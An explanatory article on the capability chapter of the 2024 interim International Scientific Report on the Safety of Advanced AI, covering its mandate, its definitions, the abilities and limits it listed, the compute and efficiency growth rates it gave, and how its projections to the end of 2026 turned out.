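# AI capabilities and progress in the 2024 interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI

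## What was the interim report, and what did it mean by general-purpose AI?

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, surveys research on what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what harm it might cause and which technical methods might limit that harm. An international group of 75 experts contributed to it, and the UK government published it as an interim report on 17 May 2024, a few days before a summit of governments in Seoul. Two full editions have followed, in January 2025 and February 2026. The interim report's second chapter, on capabilities, covers what AI could do in early 2024, how fast the computing power, data and methods behind it were improving, and a projection to the end of 2026. It also records an unresolved disagreement between experts who expected slow progress and others who expected extremely rapid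 progress.

The project began at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", their term for the most advanced models, and the UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a one-page statement from the summit's second day, limited the experts to summarising existing research. They were to produce no new material and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. Bengio's blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) named the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration.

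The group had about six months to produce the report. In his closing note, Bengio calls it the product of "extremely rapid collaboration" and acknowledges that it leaves out many important issues or covers them only briefly.

### Who wrote it, and who had the last word

The 75 experts, not counting Bengio, were 32 members of an Expert Advisory Panel, 16 writers, 26 senior advisers and a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one panel member. Okolo (2024), one of the writers, recalls in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* contributing the analysis of languages and cultures that AI systems represent poorly. Another writer, Tamay Besiroglu, came from Epoch AI, the research group that supplied the chapter's chart of training compute.

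The panel advised and did not decide. Under the rules of February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), its members commented on drafts, while Bengio had the final say on scope, on who joined the writing group and on the wording itself. The executive summary puts this a little differently: the experts "collectively had full discretion over its content". Read together with the rules, that is best taken as a claim about governments. No ministry could strike out a sentence, though the chair could. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily give the views of any one contributor, or of any government that supported the work. (The UK also housed the secretariat, in its AI Safety Institute, and owns the copyright.)

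Panel members who still disagreed with the near-final draft could have their disagreement printed in an appendix. The only one listed there is Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, then at Science Foundation Ireland, who thought the tone excessively negative. The report says that the future of AI is open, but he thought its language could leave readers believing that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, which could weaken its effect on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulation that might help. He considered it a significant omission that the report did not discuss human rights assessments made before developers build and deploy a system. His request about regulation was in tension with the report's mandate, which ruled out policy advice, although a report can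 describe a regulation without recommending it. Seoighe later told Silicon Republic, in *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), that he had worked as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so the objections may not have been his alone.

None of this concerns the capability chapter, but the other 31 panel members did not all agree about capabilities. The experts state in the executive summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the main text includes the largest of these disagreements, which is about the pace of progress.

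### What counted as evidence

AI researchers often post their papers months before a journal could print them, and many never submit them to one. The rules therefore allowed sources without peer review, provided the writers cited only high-quality work. The interim report lists six criteria for quality. Five describe careful scholarship: an original contribution, full and accurate use of earlier literature, good-faith discussion of objections, a clear and critical account of methods, and openness about limitations. The sixth is influence in the scientific community, which depends on how other people received the work. This criterion counts against papers too new to have influenced anybody, which may be the ones that matter most in a field moving this fast.

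It is hard to tell how strictly the writers applied the list. The references include Meta's web page for its Llama 3 model and the user documentation for Midjourney, an image generator, and readers would not expect either to discuss objections. These sources matter little to the report, since they mainly identify products.

The treatment of companies matters more for the capability chapter. Bengio deliberately took no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest. This choice had a drawback, because companies have been the main driver of recent advances in capabilities, as the closing note acknowledges. The panel still included Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group, who was Japan's nominee, and the report still used evidence that companies had produced. For example, the writers cite Anthropic, which makes Claude 3, for the finding that the model came close to graduate-level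 experts on science questions.

To alert readers to such cases, the reference list puts an asterisk beside anything an AI company published and any preprint (a paper posted without peer review) with at least half its authors at an AI company. Ten of the first fourteen references have one. The authorship test applies only to preprints, so some papers by company researchers are unmarked. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of molecules, has no asterisk because it appeared in the journal *Nature*. Neither does the 2017 conference paper in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current models.

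The next edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025; the 2025 Report), added company reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI joined them for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; the 2026 Report). Reviewers could comment, but the writers kept control of the text. The 2025 Report was planned for the last quarter of 2024 but came out in January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris that February. It had 96 contributors and covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. The 2026 Report draws on over 100 experts and on evidence from before December 2025. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities. Its panel has nominees from 29 countries. The United States, which had a nominee on both earlier panels, is not listed.

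### What counts as general-purpose AI

The governments at Bletchley had asked about frontier AI, but the interim report covers "general-purpose AI" instead. Its definition starts by distinguishing models from systems. A model is the mathematical core, the "engine" of an application. A system is a product that people can use, made of one or more models and other components, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT, the app that ran on it, is a system. The two are easy to confuse. Figures for training compute describe models, while most people experience AI through systems.

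The interim report calls an AI model general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task, or if developers can adapt it to do them. A system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model or on a specialised model derived from one. A hospital tool that a developer made by retraining a language model on medical notes would therefore qualify even if it did only one job, but a program trained from scratch for that job would not.

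That second program would be "narrow AI", which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, the glossary's example. The report leaves out narrow AI partly for lack of time, but notes that it can also do serious harm, for instance in hiring or medicine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Despite the similar name, the report calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept". GPT-4 met the definition of general-purpose AI in 2024, regardless of how intelligent one thought it was.

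The boundary with narrow AI is harder to draw. A model need not handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and speech, to count as general-purpose, and it may work within a single scientific field. The interim report therefore includes models that work with proteins, which can predict how a protein folds and generate useful new ones, among other protein-related tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues later explained that researchers can adapt a model that learned to predict protein structure to other uses, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them. One could reply that these are "a few very similar tasks", which would make the model narrow AI. The answer depends on how different two tasks must be to count as separate, and the interim report gives no measure of that. The 2025 Report's definition requires "sufficiently distinct tasks" within a domain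 but doesn't settle how distinct is sufficient. Bengio had admitted in the closing note that any subgroup of AI is hard to define cleanly.

The interim report further restricts its focus to general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best systems of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This makes its subject very close to frontier AI, which the Bletchley summit had defined as models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced ones. The threshold moves as models improve. By the 2025 report, the examples were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and AlphaFold 3. The grouping is odd because there is no common scale for comparing the capabilities of a chatbot and a protein model.

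### How developers make such a model

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected nodes and are loosely inspired by the brain. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Developers choose the architecture, meaning the broad types of calculation that the network performs, but training sets the weights. The interim report gives an example in which a model receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and predicts the 501st. At first its predictions are random. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. The article itself supplies the answer, so no one has to label the text, and developers can therefore use large amounts of ordinary text from the internet.

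The model predicts the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, about 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of 1. The scaling laws in the same chapter predict the average of this error over a large body of text, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

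Every prediction takes a great many additions and multiplications. Their number is the compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (The interim report is careless here. In its glossary "FLOPS" means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, while a chart caption uses the same letters for the total in a training run.)

Training on this scale, with large amounts of varied data, is called pre-training. It gives the model its general background knowledge and usually takes more compute than any other stage. It runs for weeks or months on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which carry out many calculations at once. Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, on 6,144 chips for 50 days. According to the interim report, pre-training usually uses thousands of GPUs. The figure is tens of thousands in the 2025 Report and tens or hundreds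 of thousands in the 2026 Report.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, which is not the same as answering a question well. Fine-tuning closes much of that gap by training the model further on examples of good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or with rewards and penalties for its outputs. This stage needs less compute than pre-training but far more human labour, with thousands of contracted workers who may supply millions of judgements.

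Post-training covers everything developers do to improve a model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The interim report also includes giving the model tools, wording its instructions better, having it work through a problem in steps, and generating several answers and picking the best. These other methods can leave the weights unchanged, and some improve results by using more computation each time the model answers. Computation used to produce answers is called inference compute, as distinct from training compute. Since 2024, developers have added a form of fine-tuning that relies less on human judgement and rewards answers that can be verified as correct, as in mathematics or programming. Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat it as a standard part of post-training.

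Developers then build the model into a system and release it. The public could use GPT-4 only through a limited interface, whereas Meta let anyone download the weights of Llama 3. Many developers keep changing a system after release to add abilities or fix weaknesses that users have found, so a test result from launch day may not describe the system people are using six months later.

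## What did the report say AI could and could not do in May 2024?

Bengio and the other contributors begin their account of abilities by warning that AI research has no widely accepted definition of a capability. Researchers can observe only what a system did in a particular context, which includes the tools it had and the exact wording of the prompt. They form an impression of what it can do from many such observations. A model that solves nine out of ten algebra problems can apparently do algebra, but its score might have been different with other problems or different wording.

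Impressions of what a model can do can be too low or too high. Researchers and users have often found better ways to use a model after its release, such as asking it to "think step by step", so earlier tests had underestimated it. Tests of a model alone also miss what it can do with a web browser. But a model may do well on the tested cases and fail on slightly different ones. Inability is harder to establish than ability, because one working program shows that a model can write a program under those conditions, while a model that has failed a hundred times might still succeed with a better prompt.

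### What most experts agreed on

According to the interim report, most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could help programmers and write short programs, hold a fluent conversation over several turns, and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. They also agreed that it could not do useful robotic work such as household chores, reliably avoid false statements, or develop entirely novel complex ideas.

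The report cites no survey for this agreement, and some of the entries are vague. It is easy to check whether a robot has loaded the dishwasher, but the list doesn't specify how often a "reliable" model may be wrong or how to test whether an idea is entirely novel.

A longer passage pairs six abilities with six weaknesses:

| Ability | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Knowledge: models hold a vast range of facts from the internet | Inconsistency: they miss subtle factual differences and contradict themselves |
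| Creativity: they produce new text and images | Hallucination: they invent citations, biographies and facts |
| Common sense: they can work through fairly complex everyday problems | Causality: they may not have identified the causes behind a correct answer |
| Formal reasoning: they solve some problems in mathematics, programming and science | Compositionality: they have trouble combining many simple steps |
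| Forecasting: they can estimate the probability of some future events | Novel concepts: they seem to have little ability to form new ones |
| Simulation: they can play characters in a virtual world | Embodiment: they cannot yet control physical robots effectively |

Creativity and hallucination are arguably the same behaviour, which is welcome in a short story but harmful in a medical record. Forecasting and novel concepts are much less closely related. According to the report, researchers often use words such as "reasoning" loosely and experts dispute whether the models really reason, but there was a general consensus that the models' reasoning was below human level.

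### What the cited experiments found

The report's evidence that models are weak at combining steps comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models on problems that can be solved by following an exact procedure. The problems were long multiplications, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. Because the procedure determines every intermediate result, the team could see where a model went wrong. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right.

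Too little training on multiplication might have explained that score, so the team fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplications up to a certain size. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but still failed at larger ones. Training it on written-out intermediate steps did not help with larger problems either. Of the unfamiliar multiplications it got right, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was matching patterns it had memorised.

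They also argued mathematically that errors accumulate over many steps. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, this is about 37% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500.

The conclusion depends on how often the model recovers from a mistake. Let c be the probability that a step brings a wrong calculation back to the correct value, and let s(n) be the chance of being correct after n steps. Then

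s(n) = (1 − ε) s(n−1) + c (1 − s(n−1)),

which settles at c / (c + ε). If c is tiny compared with ε, long calculations almost always fail. Dziri and colleagues could reasonably assume this, because in their setting a model recovered only by luck. But if the model, or a program attached to it, checks the work and raises c to 0.1, the same error rate of 0.01 gives a success rate of about 91%. The argument therefore applies mainly to models that write out an answer from start to finish without checking it.

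The interim report goes further than Dziri and colleagues, saying that the Transformer architecture has "fundamental limitations" in principle. Dziri and colleagues note that a Transformer could in theory perform all three of their tasks, but argue that it is unlikely to do so reliably. The interim report is more careful in its next remark, which says that the practical relevance of these limits was unclear.

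A different experiment showed that a model trained on a fact stated in one order may be unable to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 facts with the description before the name and 30 with the name first, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

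The team then tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the famous child of the parents in those pairs, it succeeded only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in the training data, or in which order. They also found that a model can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure concerns what a model learns in training and doesn't show that it cannot follow the logic.

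The reversal curse also depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, compared with zero for Llama, which predicts text from left to right. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. The interim report uses the curse as an example of how AI reasoning differs from human reasoning, and illustrates it with Olaf Scholz, the ninth Chancellor of Germany. The experiments support this for left-to-right models that see a fact in only one order, but a fact as well known as Scholz being the ninth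 Chancellor probably appears online in both orders.

The interim report says that systems that look up information can match the combined forecasts of experts. This slightly overstates the result in its source, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a system that searches the news, summarises what it finds, obtains six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4 and averages them after discounting the extremes. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all published after the models' training data ended.

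The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The system averaged 0.179, and the platforms' combined human forecasts (the crowd) averaged 0.149. GPT-4 without news scored 0.208, so the system closed about half of the gap to the crowd. The system beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, on early forecasts where the crowd was unsure and the search had found at least five relevant articles. These were 22% of the forecasts, and both scores on them were only slightly better than 0.25.

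Other studies differ on how close the models came to human forecasters. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), GPT-4 scored 0.20 in a real tournament and the human crowd scored 0.07. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled forecasts from several models, which scored 0.20 against the human crowd's 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second result fits the interim report's wording better, though it does not establish that the models and the crowd were equally accurate. Because the questions differed in difficulty, scores are comparable only between models and people who answered the same questions.

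### How much to trust the test scores

The benchmark results show that performance depends strongly on how people use a model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 42.5% about two years after the test's release. Researchers later let GPT-4 write and run code to check its own solutions, and its score rose to 84.3%, close to that of expert human testers.

Anthropic based its finding about Claude 3 and graduate-level science on GPQA, a test in biology, physics and chemistry whose questions are meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. The test was created after Claude 3's initial training, so the model is less likely to have already seen the answers.

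Leaked answers were a serious problem on other benchmarks. Some developers had accidentally included the solutions to benchmark questions in their training text, which can let a model score well without the ability being tested. Even without the exact answers, a model may have memorised the usual pattern of a problem and fail when the pattern changes. Neither explanation easily accounts for the improvement on MATH, because both scores came from GPT-4 and any leaked answers should have raised its first score too.

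The comparisons with people are also shaky. The figure for human performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, comes from one graduate student. Annotators often disagree about the correct answer because they differ in culture or expertise. A person who understands a task can usually handle odd versions of it, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. "Human-level" in the interim report's charts therefore means a score similar to some people's on one particular test.

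### How the list has changed

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published a new version of the list:

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Can help programmers and write short programs | Can write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks; cannot carry out projects of several days independently |
| Conversation | Can converse over several turns | Can converse in many languages; performs worse in those with little presence online |
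| Known problems | Can solve textbook mathematics and science | Can solve exam-style questions at graduate level |
| New ideas | Cannot develop entirely novel complex ideas | Cannot solve problems that need novel insight or a lot of compositional reasoning |
| False statements | Cannot reliably avoid them | Cannot avoid them with very high reliability |
| Robotics | Cannot do useful tasks such as household work | Cannot do useful tasks such as household work |

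The new list also includes generating realistic images and short videos, and helping with scientific research tasks such as literature reviews and data analysis. By then the best models scored above 80% on GPQA, and in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Much of this improvement came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

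In February 2026, the experts still listed new ideas as a limit of AI, although some results already challenged it. Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems that discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. Other systems, under high-level human guidance, designed new proteins for medical use, which researchers later validated in a laboratory.

Such advances often depended less on the capabilities of the newest models than on how researchers had built those models into larger systems, so it is hard to tell how much of a new idea came from the model itself.

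The 2024 list had no test for telling novelty from the recombination of known techniques, so one could object that these results recombine such techniques. Many human discoveries do too. The 2026 wording doesn't define novel insight either, but it adds heavy compositional reasoning, the weakness that Dziri and colleagues had measured in GPT-4.

AI has improved a lot at software work. Bengio and colleagues cite evaluations in which the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. They also describe a study in which an agent's code worked but needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it.

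The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to test for this problem by grading whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison Anthropic (November 2026) published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a larger scale, Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. But Anthropic and a partner company ran the project, so it is better evidence of how much work a model can do than of how independently it can work.

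Models had improved by February 2026 but still made false statements, as the interim report described in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that even systems that excel at complex tasks invent citations and facts, and that irrelevant details in a mathematics problem can considerably reduce accuracy. Accuracy also varies by subject. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

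Models could also give different answers to identical or similar questions, so a model that answered correctly once could be wrong the next time. They sometimes failed at tasks that people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. Users did not always notice the errors, because a wrong answer could sound as fluent and confident as a right one.

**Robotics** is the only entry the experts left unchanged in February 2026. Robots had improved. Using models that connect vision and language to movement, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, they could take an instruction like "clean the kitchen" and carry out a series of steps in a controlled room they had not seen before. According to Bengio and colleagues, they still coped badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events, both common in a real kitchen.

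## How fast did it say compute, data and efficiency were growing, and did the growth continue?

The interim report attributes the abilities of AI in 2024 mainly to developers continuing to put more resources into training and to improve their methods. It gives five yearly growth rates, each for a single model. The last column below, which is not in the original, compounds these rates over three years.

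| What grew | Growth per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | 4x | 64x |
| Size of the training dataset | 2.5x | about 16x |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 1.5x to 3x | 3.4x to 27x |
| Energy used by chips during training | 3x | 27x |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x | 2.2x |

### Where the rates came from

Many of these figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch estimates it. One method is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted a trend to such estimates in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found that training compute had doubled about every six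 months since the early 2010s, or about 4x a year.

Epoch expects its estimates to be off by no more than 2x, but allows for errors of up to 5x on newer models whose developers disclosed little, such as GPT-4. At 4x a year, a fivefold error equals 14 months of growth.

Efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors compared 231 language models of different sizes and dates. If a newer model predicted text as well as an older one trained with twice the compute, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. By this measure, the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

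Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch researcher in the interim report's writing group, led that study with Anson Ho. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that good data were scarce and that the method did not cover tasks such as coding and mathematics. None of this makes the numbers suspect, but an error in Epoch's database could affect several of the rates at once, as well as any check on them, because Epoch is still the main public source on training compute.

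### Do the rates fit together?

The interim report does not check its growth rates against one another. If compute grows 4x a year and each dollar buys 1.3x as much compute each year, spending has to grow by 4 / 1.3, or about 3x a year. The report uses the same 1.3x rate for energy efficiency, so energy use should also grow about 3x a year, which matches the table.

The 1.3x leaves out part of the improvement in hardware. The interim report mentions a further gain of 10x to 100x from specialised circuits and from calculating with less precise numbers, which is faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, chips became 12x more energy-efficient over ten years, and lower precision contributed another 8x. The 12x alone is 1.3x a year, but the two together are 1.6x. Developers also trained for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs,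 so buying more chips accounts for only part of the remaining 3x.

Halving the compute needed every eight months means that efficiency grows 2.8x a year, close to the top of the 1.5x to 3x range. The range probably comes from another statement in the chapter, that efficiency in image recognition, game-playing and language had risen tenfold every two to five years, or 1.6x to 3.2x a year. But the confidence interval for language models alone runs from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, so the upper limit of 3x looks too low for the models the chapter mostly covers.

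The report's growth rates for data are less consistent. Datasets grew from about two billion tokens for the original Transformer in 2017 to over three trillion in 2023, which is 3.4x a year. The same paragraph gives growth of 10x every three years, or 2.2x a year, and the report's headline rate is 2.5x a year. Growth calculated from two chosen models will often differ from a trend fitted to many.

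The chapter gives a ten-billion-fold increase in training compute between 2010 and 2023, but thirteen years of growth at 4x a year would give only a 67-million-fold increase. The larger figure compares the average notable model of 2010, at 10^15 FLOP, with Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a published compute figure, at 10^25 FLOP. Both compute figures may well be right, but their ratio doesn't measure growth for any one group of models.

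### The projection for the end of 2026

Bengio and the other contributors wrote that if recent trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40x to 100x more compute than the largest existing ones, using methods that were 3x to 20x more compute-efficient. Multiplying the two ranges gives the equivalent of a 120x to 2,000x increase in compute with unchanged methods.

The executive summary compares the future models with the most compute-intensive ones "published in 2023", but the chapter compares them with those "currently published", meaning as of May 2024. At 4x a year, compute would grow 64x in three years, near the middle of the 40x to 100x range. It would reach 40x in 2.7 years and 100x in 3.3 years, so the range roughly matches growth to the end of 2026 from a start between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. The efficiency figures fit the later start better, since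 growth of 1.5x to 3x a year gives 3x to 19x over 2.7 years.

Neither version specifies which model it starts from. If it is Inflection-2, the target for the end of 2026 is 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. But Inflection-2 was only the largest model with a published compute figure. Elsewhere, the chapter describes Google's Word2vec (2013), trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, as using around a billion times less compute than current frontier models. Taken literally, that means frontier models used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which raises the target to between 1.2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

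### Did training runs get that large?

In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the compute of Inflection-2, so the projection came true almost 18 months early if measured from the lower starting point. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, and on assumptions about how far the company had scaled up from Grok 3.

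Larger runs may well have taken place since. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run ever, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same chip count in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but declined to discuss the model's size or architecture.

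Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* still allows a rough estimate. It calculates that 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, working at 30% of their top speed, would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. At the same rate, 100,000 of them would perform 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but runs at about half the speed, the 100,000 chips would perform 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

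| Largest model at the start | Target for end of 2026 (40x to 100x) | Grok 4 | Astra, if it trained for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 50x | 70x to 140x |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 | 17x | 23x to 47x |

With the higher starting point, Astra reaches the target only if it trained for at least 86 days with 8-bit numbers, or 171 days with 16-bit numbers. OpenAI has disclosed neither the length of the run nor the precision. It is also unclear how much of the work counts as one training run, since Brockman says that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. So the compute projection was probably right, and it seems unlikely to have been far too high, but only a few companies know whether the largest run of 2026 used 50 or 150 times as much compute as the largest run of 2023.

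Other developers' figures are missing too. SpaceX said in a May 2026 stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was in training at its Colossus II data centre. Any model trained there could be much larger than Grok 4. Even in 2023, only 44 of 70 notable base models had a known compute value, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may infer a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is a weak basis for separating compute from efficiency, because a model with better methods will look like one with more compute.

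Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, slightly faster than the interim report's 4x. This is consistent with yearly growth of 3.5x in training costs and 1.49x in chip performance per dollar, which multiply to 5.2x. But 5x is an average over six years, and growth was uneven. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI correctly expected GPT-6 to be larger again.

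### Did efficiency improve as much?

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months from spring 2024 to the end of 2026, training would become about 16x more efficient, towards the upper end of the projected 3x to 20x. Whether this happened is less certain than for compute. Much of the past improvement came from replacing an older network design with the Transformer, a change that can't be repeated.

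Newer estimates vary a great deal, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They used only openly available models, to exclude changes in profit margins, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. They found an improvement of about 3x a year in the cost of running models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists this estimate alongside the eight-month halving and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

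MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate than any of these. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. This includes models from developers who follow the leaders and can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's answers. The 60× figure also depends on subjective weights for the different levels. It can hardly be a steady rate for the whole period of the projection, because a developer could then now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 2 × 10^20, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

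The estimates near 3x a year would put the efficiency gain close to the top of the projected range. Only Amodei's estimate, which is a guess, comes from inside a leading company, where the newest methods are.

### What could have stopped the growth?

The interim report names four possible bottlenecks: data, energy, chips and money.

**Data** was the limit that more spending could not easily remove. Developers already trained on trillions of words, and some researchers expected a shortage of good online text to slow scaling by 2030. Developers could train on the same text several times. Four passes helped roughly as much as four times the data, with smaller benefits after that. But a dataset growing 2.5x a year grows fourfold in 18 months, so four passes would delay a shortage by only about 18 months. Training on computer code had helped language performance about as much as doubling the text.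 AI-generated text could fill gaps, but might improve models less than real data.

Public evidence on data is thinner than on the other three. In September 2025, Epoch AI still thought a lack of high-quality data might hold back GPT-6. OpenAI evidently found enough for a larger run, and its *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets" on pre-training as well as on reinforcement learning. But Brockman hasn't given details, so it's unclear how much of the compute was used to train on new text. More data also doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

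**Energy** has not stopped the growth so far. The interim report cites a forecast that AI would need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2026, which is a constant 8 gigawatts, or about as much as Austria or Finland uses. It also mentions a site with a 960-megawatt supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's.

Data centres of that size now exist. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in August 2026 that the computing equipment at xAI's Memphis site could draw 946 megawatts, and projected 1,531 megawatts for early 2027. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get power quickly. Epoch AI says developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

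The 70 TWh figure was only a minimum, and it was probably too low. Epoch AI's study of decentralised training estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster of new chips would match the computing power of all the AI chips then in use. At three-quarters of full power, which is typical during training, the cluster would use 66 TWh a year. The actual stock of chips included older ones that need more electricity for the same work, and it has grown since. Single training runs use only a small part of this electricity. Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours by Epoch's estimate, less than half a percent of 70 TWh.

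**Chips** were already scarce in 2024, and a new semiconductor plant takes three to five years to build, so supply cannot rise quickly. The shortage has continued, though a lack of plants was not always the cause. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processors into one unit) rather than the processors themselves. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as exceeding supply.

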